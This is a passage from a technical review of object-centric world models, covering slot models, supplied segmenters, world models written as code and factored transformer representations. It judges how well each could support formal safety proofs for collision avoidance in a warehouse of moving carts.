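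Feng and colleagues checked the inferred links in a simulated world of coloured shapes where the true links are known. Their error measure counts wrong links and is zero for a perfect graph. With three objects, the error was 0.09 for links drawn from scores, 0.06 for the independence test, and 0.12 for links read from the attention weights of a model without an explicit graph. With nine objects, the errors rose to 0.27, 0.35 and 0.41. Modelling the links explicitly therefore helps, but every method gets worse as objects are added, and a sparse graph is most useful when there are many objects.

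The measure treats missing and extra links alike, but a missing link can make a proof unsound, while an extra one only makes the abstraction larger.

The sparse graph clearly improves control. On Libero, a benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm, FIOC-WM succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. When Feng and colleagues replaced the inferred links with a fully connected graph, the rate fell to 63 per cent. They also trained FIOC-WM to push or switch three objects, then tested it with more objects without retraining the world model. With eight objects, it still succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two widely used agents whose world models have a monolithic latent, did worse: DreamerV3 fell from 96 per cent to 44, and TD-MPC2 from 97 to 53.

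Part of this advantage comes from FIOC-WM's two-level policy rather than its slots. The upper level chooses which objects should interact, and the lower level chooses how to make them interact. Without the upper level, the success rate on Libero drops to 58 per cent, below DreamerV3's 65 per cent and TD-MPC2's 76 per cent. In most of the environments, including Libero, FIOC-WM's world model also learned from episodes collected by already trained DreamerV3 agents, so its data efficiency depends partly on earlier exploration by agents that used a monolithic model.

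Other causal approaches have had less success so far. Causal-JEPA, a slot model from 2026, learns by intervening on the latent states of individual objects. Spieler and colleagues report that it performs worse than the best models without slots on a task of pushing a T-shaped block.

### World models with and without slots

The clearest evidence comes from studies that remove the slots from a system and keep the rest.

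Mosbach and colleagues built eight tasks in which a simulated robot arm has to touch, push or lift one object among several. The target is red, or the reddest object present, in half of the tasks and the odd one out in the rest, where the agent has to compare the objects. SOLD learns its behaviour entirely inside rollouts of its world model. The version without slots replaces the slot encoder and decoder with standard convolutional networks.

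Slot-MPC plans while it acts, searching for actions that bring its predicted slots close to those of an image of the finished task. Its world model learns from random exploration. A separate policy learns to imitate a few expert demonstrations and supplies the first guess for each plan.

In *Dyn-O*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name to predict video games. They used 200 levels of each game for training and measured how well the model predicted 20 steps ahead on 500 levels it had not seen. In the version without slots, the latent state consists of 196 vectors, one for each patch of the image, and nothing in that state corresponds to an object.

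| Test | With slots | Same method without slots | Best other world model without slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLD, red-target tasks, average success | 89.4% | 55.1% | 84.2% (TD-MPC2) |
| SOLD, odd-one-out tasks, average success | 74.6% | 6.9% | 33.1% (DreamerV3) |
| Slot-MPC, pressing a button | 64% | 62% | 64% (DreamerV3) |
| Slot-MPC, pulling a lever | 52% | 48% | 56% (DreamerV3) |
| Slot-MPC, stacking blocks | 42% | 20% | 30% (DreamerV3) |
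| Slot-MPC, fitting a square nut | 22% | 4% | 0% (DreamerV3) |
| Dyn-O, perceptual image error (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.42 (DreamerV3) |

The 68-point gap on SOLD's odd-one-out tasks overstates the effect of slots. The slotless version does badly even on the red-target tasks, where DreamerV3 reaches 82 per cent, so the rest of the architecture probably does not suit a latent state without slots. DreamerV3 is a fairer comparison, and SOLD still succeeds more than twice as often as DreamerV3 on the odd-one-out tasks. Slots bring no such advantage when the agent only has to find and move a red block. DreamerV3 pushed the block successfully in 97 per cent of attempts and SOLD in 83 per cent. SOLD learned from fewer episodes than either competitor on seven of the eight tasks, even counting the episodes used to pretrain the encoder.

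Mosbach and colleagues also found that the encoder depends heavily on its training data. The pretraining data came from random actions, which almost never lift a block. When the encoder stayed frozen after pretraining, the target block dissolved in the reconstructed image as the arm picked it up. Training the encoder further on the agent's own experience fixed this.

For Slot-MPC, the versions differ by one episode out of 50 on the button and two on the lever. They differ by eleven on stacking and nine on the square nut, which is hard to attribute to chance. When Spieler and colleagues switched planning off and let the imitation policy act alone on the slots, it still stacked the blocks in 36 per cent of episodes and fitted the nut in 18 per cent. Planning with the world model's predictions added only three episodes on stacking and two on the nut, so most of the benefit seems to come from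 using slots as an input to the policy.

Slot-MPC's latent state is very compact by planning standards, with 512 numbers (four slots of 128) compared with 75,264 in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts patch features from a large pretrained image encoder. One planning step on the button and lever tasks takes Slot-MPC 0.42 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM. About a factor of ten of this speedup comes from a more efficient search method, since Slot-MPC takes 4.2 seconds when it samples plans as DINO-WM does.

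The same latent state is very large for verification. A cart's 100 cells come from dividing each of two coordinates into ten steps. Dividing each of a slot's 128 numbers the same way gives 10^128 local states for that slot alone. A trained encoder presumably uses only a small part of that space, but verification would require a proven description of that part. FIOC-WM comes closer to a manageable size because it compresses an object's constants and its changing variables into 6 to 16 numbers each. At ten steps per number, the changing variables of one object still have between 10^6 and 10^16 cells.

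Dyn-O gives the best evidence that slots improve prediction itself. It uses 31 to 63 slots, depending on the game, and on average predicts better than its version without slots, which uses 196 patches. In the game Bigfish, it followed individual fish to the fifteenth step, while both competitors had lost several small ones before the tenth. In Caveflyer, however, Dyn-O had an image error of 0.61, which was worse than DreamerV3's 0.53 and slightly worse than that of the version without slots.

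Dyn-O also learned what counts as an object partly from another model, rather than from pixels alone. When Wang and colleagues trained the encoder without help, it often split one fish across several slots. They therefore used SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model, to make a mask of each object during training, and restricted each slot to the pixels in one mask. They omitted the masks more and more often as training went on, with a probability that grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. In a run of 100,000 updates, half the cases would lack a mask after about 300 updates. The finished encoder works without masks.

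*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaces slots with particles. Each particle has an explicit position, size, depth and transparency, plus a vector for appearance. The paper compares this model with one that uses fixed image patches but has the same architecture and number of parameters. On real videos of robots following spoken-style instructions, the particle model scored 48 and the patch model 147 on a standard measure of distance between generated and real videos, where lower is better. On another set of robot videos, the two models scored about the same, at 163.9 and 164.4. Explicit positions would make a rule such as "no two carts in the same place" easy to write down. However, each particle can only move within a region around its original patch, so different particles would represent the same cart as it crosses the floor. The model also relies on small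 camera movements and recurring kinds of scene.

The main contrary evidence comes from ObjectZero, which Vakhitov and colleagues built on the code of EfficientZeroV2, a monolithic descendant of MuZero, keeping nearly all the settings. Both plan by tree search. On two simulated robot tasks, touching a target among distractors and lifting a block, ObjectZero did about as well as EfficientZeroV2. Slots have little to contribute when there is only one block to lift, but EfficientZeroV2 also learned about as fast on the touching task, which has several objects. ObjectZero's encoder was frozen after pretraining on random behaviour, which may have limited its performance.

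### When encoders without slots catch up

World models differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the representation. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out prediction and control and tests only whether slots help with new combinations of familiar properties. For example, can a model that has seen red cubes and blue spheres answer questions about a blue cube?

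Kapl and colleagues generated images in the style of the datasets CLEVRTex (textured geometric shapes), Super-CLEVR (vehicles) and MOVi-C (scanned household objects). In CLEVRTex, shape, size and material combine into 192 kinds of object. They reserved a fifth of these kinds for testing. The easy training set used the remaining 80 per cent, the medium one 40 per cent and the hard one 20 per cent, or about 38 kinds. For Super-CLEVR, they had to cut the shares to 10, 5 and 1 per cent to make the task difficult. Every training set had 40,000 images of three to six objects, with about 42 questions per image.

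The encoder without slots was DINOv2, a large pretrained network that represents an image as 256 patch vectors. The encoder with slots used Slot Attention to compress the same features into seven slots. A transformer with two or five layers then took the question and the patch vectors or slots as input and predicted an answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about unseen kinds of object in CLEVRTex, where slots helped most.

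| Image description and size of the reader | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 patches, two layers | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 slots, two layers | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 256 patches, five layers | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 7 slots, five layers | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots outperform patches at every level of difficulty with the small reader, but with the large reader, patches outperform slots on the easy set and match them on the hard set. On Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, the slots' lead with the small reader is at most 1.6 points. The pattern is the same with a second pretrained encoder, SigLIP2.

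The patch encoder needs more computation and data to catch up with the slots. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, it needed 1.5 times as much computation to equal them and three times as much to finish 3.5 points ahead. On the easy version of MOVi-C, it overtook them only with the large reader and all 40,000 images. When Kapl and colleagues let the reader compress the 256 patches into seven vectors by ordinary attention, accuracy usually fell, so the advantage of slots is not simply that there are fewer vectors to read. However, the slot encoder did have one advantage in that it had trained on images from each dataset before the test, whereas DINOv2 had no further training.

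Kapl and colleagues also gave the question-answering network the true properties of every object, as if the slots were perfect. It answered nearly all questions about unseen kinds of object correctly after training on the easy version of CLEVRTex, but barely reached 80 per cent after training on the hard one. Even a clean factorization, then, does not ensure that a network trained on it will handle new combinations. A dynamics model with perfect slots could fail in the same way if it was trained on too few kinds of encounter between carts.

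### From good scores to clean slots

The case for learned slots is strongest when tasks require comparing objects, when scenes contain more objects than in training, and when data or computation is limited. A verifier would need a different kind of evidence, because the 50 test episodes that Spieler and colleagues ran per task reveal little about rare failures. Under their method of computing 95 per cent confidence intervals, a system that succeeded in all 50 could still have a failure rate of 7 per cent.

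Some of these studies do examine whether slots keep information about different objects separate. Mosbach and colleagues infer from SOLD's sharp masks that each slot isolates information about its own object, but a mask shows only which pixels the decoder draws from a slot. The slot for cart 1 could also contain the position of cart 2 without changing the picture. SOLD's encoder also split the robot across three slots, which is harmless for control but breaks the rule of one slot per object.

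In Dyn-O, Wang and colleagues swapped the constant features of the player's character between two scenes and had the model predict 30 steps. Only the character's colour changed, and the other objects looked and moved as before. This is close to the test for leakage that a verifier needs, but they changed the slots directly instead of changing an object in the world and encoding the new image. They also judged the result by eye in a few examples.

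## The view that objects should be supplied, not discovered

Wang and colleagues phased out the segmentation masks that helped train Dyn-O's encoder. Other researchers see no reason to give up such help, and they take the objects from a segmenter trained on labelled masks, a detector that outputs coordinates, or a program that lists the objects as variables.

Supplying the objects has advantages for verification. A detector gives a cart's position in metres, so engineers can write "no two carts in the same place" directly and divide the floor into 100 cells. With a learned slot of 128 numbers, they would first have to find out where the slot stores the position. The people who label the training images can also decide what counts as an object. Pixels alone do not determine whether a cart carrying a crate is one object or two. Because the detector is a separate component, engineers can measure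 its error against surveyed positions before they connect it to any world model.

### Two scores for object masks

Most comparisons between supplied and discovered objects use two scores that measure how closely predicted masks match the true ones. A mask is the set of pixels assigned to one object.

The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) works on pairs of pixels that lie on objects. The two sets of masks agree on a pair if both put the pixels in the same object or both put them in different objects. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index, RI. A correction for chance, which the survey *Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) gives, turns it into the adjusted index:

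ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

Multiplied by 100, the score is 100 for perfect masks and about 0 for random ones.

Mean best overlap (mBO) compares each object's true mask with the predicted mask that fits it best. It divides the number of pixels the two masks share by the number in at least one of them, then averages the result over all objects.

Suppose an image shows two nearby carts of 100 pixels each and a distant cart of 4 pixels. The table gives the scores for some typical errors.

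| Predicted masks | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| All three correct | 100 | 100 |
| Each mask twice as large as its cart, the rest being floor | 100 | 50 |
| No mask for the distant cart, its pixels in a nearby cart's mask | 96 | 67 |
| One nearby cart split into two equal halves | 76 | 83 |

FG-ARI ignores the floor, so it does not penalise masks that spill onto it. Missing a whole cart is the worst error in the table for a collision proof, but it lowers the score by only 4 points because the cart is small in the image. *xMOD* (2025) also points out this bias towards large objects. The score can also be high when the image is not segmented at all. *SPOT* (2023) reports that a single mask over the whole image gets an FG-ARI of 49.9 on the photographs of Pascal VOC, higher than any real method it compares. Many of these photographs show only one object, so one mask groups all of the object's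 pixels correctly.

mBO catches spilled and missing masks better. Neither score can detect leakage, since both compare only masks.

### Segmenters against slots

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three slot models with two segmenters on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two datasets of computer-generated scenes built from about 1,000 scanned objects. A scene has 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. The segmenters were Segment Anything (SAM), trained on 11 million images, and High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), trained on 151,000. Neither was trained on MOVi scenes.

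| Method | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Dinosaur (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-Dinosaur (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmenter) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmenter) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The gap is widest in the crowded scenes, where HQES has more than twice the mBO of the best slot model. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the field has largely achieved its goal of representing objects separately, and that researchers should now study what these representations are useful for.

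An earlier study by the developers of FT-Dinosaur, *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2024), reports more mixed results. It tested models, including two versions of SAM, on 25,323 images from eight datasets, some synthetic and some real. One version of SAM used the largest available network, could produce any number of masks, and had its confidence threshold tuned to each dataset. The other used a smaller network and had to produce a fixed number of masks, as slot models do.

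Unrestricted SAM had a higher FG-ARI than three existing slot models on seven of the eight datasets, but the restricted version scored lower than the slot models on many of them. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the restricted version had an FG-ARI of 12.1 and the unrestricted version 44.9, both below FT-Dinosaur's 48.8. The unrestricted version's masks fitted much better there, with an mBO of 56.9 against FT-Dinosaur's 36.3. Averaged over all eight datasets, unrestricted SAM scored higher than FT-Dinosaur on both measures, with 76.1 against 67.8 in FG-ARI and 73.2 against 42.5 in mBO.

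The two versions of SAM also differ in network size, so the fixed number of masks may not explain the whole gap. A fixed number still matters for verification, because a factored state is a list of known length. If a segmenter returns seven masks for one frame and thirty for the next, someone has to decide which ones belong in that list. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) found that SAM often returns fragments and parts of objects, so a cart's wheel could get its own mask.

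Rubinstein and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used masks to classify images with misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, a standard classifier got 83.6 per cent right in its worst group of images. With HQES masks, it got 96.0 per cent when the method used the correct answer to pick the bird's mask, but only 86.8 per cent without that help. On another test, picking the mask without help gave 88.6 per cent, which was worse than the 91.9 per cent from using the whole image. They describe choosing the relevant mask as a remaining challenge.

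Newer segmenters have improved the masks more than they have improved keeping track of which objects are present. *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) compared its own method, which learns objects without labels, with one that used masks from SAM2, SAM's successor for video. The SAM2 masks were sharper and gave better scores on two measures of object separation, but SAM2 missed objects absent from the first view unless a person prompted it again. In the warehouse, a cart that entered through the loading door after the first frame would be missing from the state.

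### What encoding each mask separately guarantees

Once the masks exist, Rubinstein and colleagues compute one vector per object. They paint everything outside the mask grey, crop the image to the mask, enlarge the crop to full size, and pass it through a pretrained image encoder. If x is the image and m_i the mask of cart i, then

z_i = encoder( crop( x inside m_i, grey elsewhere ) )

For a given mask, the pixels of cart 2 have no effect on the vector for cart 1. This is true for any encoder weights, so it doesn't need to be tested. Slot Attention does not guarantee this separation, because its softmax weights are never zero.

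It covers less than it seems to, because the segmenter computes the mask from the whole image. If cart 2 moves, the border of cart 1's mask may shift, and a bad mask may include some of cart 2's pixels. Even with perfect masks, when cart 2 passes in front of cart 1, the visible part of cart 1 has a piece missing in the shape of cart 2. The vector for cart 1 therefore contains information about where cart 2 is, which counts as leakage under the definition used for slots.

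The crop also removes the cart's position, which hardly matters for recognising a bird but is essential for a collision proof. Engineers can recover the position from the mask. Velocity is harder to recover because it requires two frames and a correct match between their masks. If each position may be off by up to 5 centimetres and the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the estimated velocity may be off by as much as a metre per second.

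Some methods lack even the basic guarantee. AlphaCLIP, an encoder that Rubinstein and colleagues also tried, receives the whole image and uses the mask as a hint about where to focus. With the same HQES masks and the same help in choosing among them, it scored 89.1 per cent on Waterbirds instead of 96.0. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the background still had some influence.

### A learned world model with supplied objects

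*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) describes OC-STORM, which feeds supplied objects into a learned world model. A person marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames of a video game. In Pong, these are the two paddles and the ball. A pretrained video segmenter then follows the objects and outputs a vector for each. The world model receives these vectors along with a small copy of the image, and an agent learns to play inside the model's rollouts.

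The object vectors raised the average score on 26 Atari games from 114 to 135 per cent of human level, with 100,000 frames of training per game. Nearly all of the gain came from the 13 games in which the segmenter can reliably find every relevant object. The average rose from 148 to 186 per cent in those games and from 81 to 83 per cent in the other 13. The median over all games barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated segmenter failures in two games by randomly replacing object vectors with zeros. Scores rose with the share of objects detected, and the agent coped with some unreliable detection. Real failures are harder to cope with because they tend to recur in the same situations. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention that current video segmenters may fail to separate identical objects, which would directly affect the warehouse because its five carts are the same make and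 look alike.

Object vectors also represent walls and free space poorly, so OC-STORM keeps the image as an extra input. The image shows all the objects too, so information about every cart enters the model twice. Attention between the parts also makes the dynamics fully coupled.

OC-STORM's latent state is already discrete, which a verifier could use. Each object has 16 variables with 16 possible values each, giving 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19, local states per object. The part for the image has about 10^48 states. These sets are finite without any gridding, but they are far too large to list. Zhang and colleagues do not attempt a safety proof, and their only evidence for the segmenter and the dynamics is test scores.

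### World models written as programs

Another approach replaces the learned dynamics with code. In WorldCoder, a system from 2024, a large language model writes a Python program that computes the next state from a list of objects and an action, and revises it until it fits the observed transitions. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split this single program into hundreds of small ones. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, another that the player moves left at a certain speed on a platform. The model combines them feature by feature:

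P(next state | history) = Π_f (1/Z_f) Π_i p_i(next value of f | history)^θ_i

Here f runs over features such as the player's horizontal velocity, p_i is the prediction of program i, θ_i is its learned weight, and Z_f makes the probabilities of each feature's possible values add up to one. The product over f assumes the features are independent given the history, an assumption the patch of oil would again violate.

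The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) counts formal verification among the benefits of writing a world model as code. The code shows which objects each rule mentions, so no statistical test is needed to find a rule's scope. But the programs that PoE-World learns are poorly suited to a safety proof, because the method allows for errors by assigning some probability to values that no program predicts. Unless a separate hard constraint rules it out, a cart in such a model could jump anywhere with a small probability, so a verifier could at best bound the probability of a collision.

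The predictions are also often wrong. On random frames of the game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the complete next state correctly 31 per cent of the time and WorldCoder 10 per cent. Both systems received their objects from an extraction tool that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch by hand for each game. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went back to a single program and gave the language model a file describing the game's layout and controls. For the actions the agent chose, Mind-Studio predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead in 48.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for PoE-World in the same set-up.

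A readable program can still have the wrong couplings. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested several such methods on a simulated arm with two joints, where the state lists the joint angles and the fingertip position, which the angles determine. Yet every baseline, with each of three language models, treated the fingertip as a separate point floating in the plane. A proof based on such a program could cover fingertip positions that the arm never reaches and omit ones that it does.

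Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) object in *OPINE-World* that earlier program-based methods must be given an accurate list of objects, which is rarely available. In their system, a language model writes both the code that extracts objects from the image and the code for the dynamics, and revises the two together. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no stated rules, the system with GPT-5.5 completed 21 of the 25 public games and raised the score for efficient play from 0.5 to 84.3 per cent.

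They also compared ways of organising the code, using one game with many interactions. Programs that had to define the rules separately for each type of object predicted unseen transitions worst. The successful programs organised the state by object but computed interactions in shared code, because strongly coupled effects are hard to assign to any one object. This suggests that it may be easier to separate a state cleanly into objects than to separate the rules of change by object.

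OPINE-World accepts a program when it exactly reproduces every recorded transition. Courtis and colleagues state that this check guarantees nothing about objects the agent has not yet visited.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) also uses "verified" in a narrow sense. A program passes if it runs and preserves certain declared properties on a set of test states. In three small worlds with known rules, the accepted programs were exact in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step directly completed none. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, the same checks accepted every program, but none followed the rules correctly in all cases. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their method does not cover turning camera images into lists of objects.

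### A safety proof that assumes a good detector

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) prove safety for an agent that sees only images. A detector extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety. A guard checks each proposed action against these positions and replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. The agent still learns from the full image, so it can pursue rewards that depend on things the detector does not extract.

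The guard comes from a theorem about a model with real-valued positions and speeds:

init → [ (ctrl; plant)* ] safe

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", it stays safe however often the controller picks an allowed action ("ctrl") and the world responds ("plant"). The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof using formulas instead of a list of cells, so the model needs no grid.

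In the simplest example, a vehicle moves along a line towards a fixed obstacle. At distance d and speed v, it may choose acceleration a for the next T seconds only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

where B is its braking power. The condition leaves enough room to travel for T seconds and then brake to a stop, plus a margin ε that covers position errors of up to ε/2. Take a cart moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared, makes a decision every tenth of a second, and has a detector accurate to 5 centimetres. It may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared only when the obstacle is more than 1.41 metres away. It may keep its speed beyond 1.30 metres, and closer than that it has to slow down. A less accurate detector only makes the cart stop earlier. With several obstacles, the guard checks each detected position in turn, so this part of the work grows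 by addition.

Hunt and colleagues tested the method in four simple simulated environments, including one in which a car follows another. A standard learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per environment during training. With the guard, it took none, and its final reward was about the same or higher.

The proof covers the step from detected positions to safe behaviour. It assumes that at least one safe action is always available and that the model of the world allows every movement that can happen. For five carts that all move, engineers would therefore have to supply a model of what the other four might do. The detector must also locate every relevant object to within a known distance in every image, and someone must know an upper bound on the number of objects.

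Of these assumptions, which Hunt and colleagues call mild, the one about the detector is hard to meet with a camera in a warehouse. They trained their detector on artificial images, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a single background, and it reports an object only if the network gives the object's centre a probability of at least 0.5. An obstacle that gets 0.49 has no reported position, so no choice of ε covers it. They suggest testing such detectors with tools from research on adversarial robustness, which studies how small changes to an image can cause a network to make errors.

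## The view that unstructured networks factor the world by themselves

The safety guard of Hunt and colleagues works only if a separate detector finds every relevant object. Some researchers expect that an ordinary network trained to predict what comes next will separate the factors of its world by itself, without a detector or slots, because separate factors take far less room to store than their combinations. If they are right, engineers could take the strongest world model available and read a factored state out of its monolithic latent.

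*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) is the main support for this view. It derives how many dimensions a network needs with and without factoring, then counts the dimensions trained networks use.

### What a predictor has to remember

A predictor that cannot observe the carts directly has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every state they might be in. For one cart on 100 cells, the belief consists of 100 probabilities that add up to one, so 99 numbers determine it. A belief about five carts together needs 10^10 − 1 numbers. But if knowing where one cart is gives no information about the others, the probability of a joint state is the product of the five carts' individual probabilities, so five separate beliefs, or 495 numbers, are enough.

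For N factors, where factor n has d_n hidden states, the two ways of storing a belief need the following numbers of dimensions:

joint: d_1 × d_2 × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d_1 − 1) + (d_2 − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

The factored form loses nothing if the belief starts as a product and every new observation keeps it a product. Shai and colleagues describe the hidden process by one matrix T^(x) for each token x that the network may receive. The matrix combines the probability of producing x with the probabilities of moving between hidden states. The factors are conditionally independent if every such matrix splits into one matrix per factor:

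T^(x) = T_1^(x) ⊗ T_2^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix or vector by every entry of the other. If the present belief is a product of beliefs η_1 to η_N, then

(η_1 ⊗ … ⊗ η_N) T^(x) = (η_1 T_1^(x)) ⊗ … ⊗ (η_N T_N^(x))

After rescaling, each term on the right is the new belief about one factor, computed from only the old belief about that factor and the token. The factors may still influence each other, as long as the tokens fully reveal that influence.

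### Five hidden factors in one stream of tokens

To test which form networks learn, Shai and colleagues built a data source from five small random processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At every step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. A single integer from 0 to 431 encodes the combination, so the five parts are not visible in the integer itself. A four-layer transformer received sequences of eight such integers and learned to predict the next one.

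The joint form needs 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the factored form needs 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's internal activity. This count would be 135 for the joint form and 10 for the factored form. The measured count started at about 100 and settled at 11.

The network in the main experiment was 120 numbers wide, too few to hold all 242 dimensions. But networks 480 numbers wide also learned the factored form, so lack of space does not explain the result.

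A low dimension count does not prove that each factor has its own dimensions. To test this, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one factor while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions of activity changed. If the five sets of directions were exactly perpendicular, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of the space they span together. After training, they added up to 14, while the combined space had 12 dimensions. Overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of factors, though only in each factor's two strongest directions. The separation is good but inexact, so some leakage probably remains.

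The network also separated the factors when each process depended on those before it in a chain. Recurrent networks gave similar but less clear results, especially when they were wide.

With ten steps per dimension, the 242-dimensional joint form has 10^242 cells, too many for a verifier to manage. The factored form has 10 dimensions, divided into five factors of two. Each factor has 100 cells, which gives 500 local states and 10^10 joint states, as many as the five carts have. Factoring would thus reduce the latent state to the size of the warehouse problem, but the state explosion in that problem would still have to be solved.

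### Factoring at the expense of correlations

Shai and colleagues then deliberately made the factored form inaccurate. They replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. The input doesn't mark which tokens were replaced, and this uncertainty makes the network's estimates of the factors depend on each other, even though the factors are independent.

Suppose, for example, that each of two carts is independently equally likely to be in the left or the right half of the floor. A camera reports that both are on the left, but one time in five it sends one of the four possible reports at random. By Bayes' rule, both carts are on the left with probability 0.85, and each of the other three arrangements has probability 0.05. Each cart, considered alone, is on the right with probability 0.1. A factored belief stores only these separate probabilities, so it puts the chance that both carts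 are on the right at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, when the correct value is 0.05.

At every noise level that Shai and colleagues tested, the network's activity first collapsed to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. It stayed factored to the end of training when there was little noise, but with a lot of noise it later spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved. At ε = 0.2, the rate in the camera example, the network ended with close to the number of dimensions in the factored form, even though that form discards information.

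A verifier therefore cannot take a factored latent state as evidence that the factors are independent. A collision involves two carts, so its probability depends on the correlations that a factored belief leaves out. Low noise makes the relative error worse. In the camera example, the correct probability that both carts are on the right is ε/4, and the factored value is ε²/4. At ε = 0.01, the factored value is 100 times too small. Training favours the more accurate form only through the average prediction score, which such errors hardly affect.

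The networks were small and trained on artificial data whose true factors the researchers knew. They also predicted tokens without taking actions into account, so they were not world models of the kind a safety proof requires. Shai and colleagues expect larger models to factor as well, because no network could hold the joint form of anything as complex as the real world.

### Factors that react to each other

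Influence in a chain runs in one direction, but carts on an open floor brake for each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that react to each other's outputs. It proves that an observer who receives all the outputs can still keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information, as long as the beliefs start independent.

The test used a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. With N agents, the factored form has 8N dimensions and the joint form has 9^N − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions compared with 59,048. Transformers trained with three, four or five agents needed almost exactly the number of dimensions predicted by the factored form to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The joint form would have needed up to 11 times as many.

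Ehrlich and colleagues also checked whether the network uses these separate beliefs. In a system of two agents, they replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those implied by the new belief. The method did not work on every process they tried.

The factoring depends on seeing every agent's output. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid the outputs of one of two agents, the number of dimensions needed for exact prediction rose from 8 to about 22. Trained networks followed the same pattern, using an average of 16 dimensions with full observation and 27 without. A cart's outputs are also hidden when it passes behind a shelf, so a network's representations of the carts may become entangled when a collision is hardest to rule out.

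Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of outputs can be written as two agents in a feedback loop, so finding such a split doesn't show that the parts are real objects. A process may have several factored descriptions, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will learn.

### Separable objects in a single vector

*Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2024) looks for similar effects in images. It compares CWM, a world model whose latent is monolithic, with CSWM, an early slot model trained on the same objective. Both learn to make their prediction resemble the encoding of the true next frame and differ from those of other frames. The five datasets range from coloured blocks on a grid to simulated collisions of three-dimensional objects.

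Saanum and colleagues ran each model forward for ten steps, or three on the most complex datasets. They then checked whether the predicted latent state was closer to the encoding of the true final frame than to any other encoding in a set of 1,000. CWM was competitive with CSWM on all five datasets and sometimes better.

One test of whether CWM kept the objects apart used pairs of images in which only one object had changed. A linear classifier had to identify that object from the absolute differences between the two images' latent vectors. With the most training data, it was right almost every time on the two simplest datasets and about 70 per cent of the time on the others. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of data. A similar model that learned from single frames, without predicting the next state, scored close to chance.

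Models trained to reconstruct images also tended to separate objects better when they had to predict the next frame. But on the most complex datasets, the version without prediction reconstructed new scenes better, even though its objects were much less separable. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a model separates objects.

The classifier measures something weaker than clean factorization, as Saanum and colleagues point out. Suppose the latent state stores the positions of two carts as

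z1 = x1 + 0.1 x2

z2 = 0.1 x1 + x2

If the carts move by similar distances, the classifier can always identify which one moved, because the corresponding number changes more. But both numbers depend on both carts. Engineers who knew this mixture could undo it, since x1 = (z1 − 0.1 z2) / 0.99. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show how the numbers are mixed, though, and a real network's encoder is nonlinear, so there may be no such simple formula.

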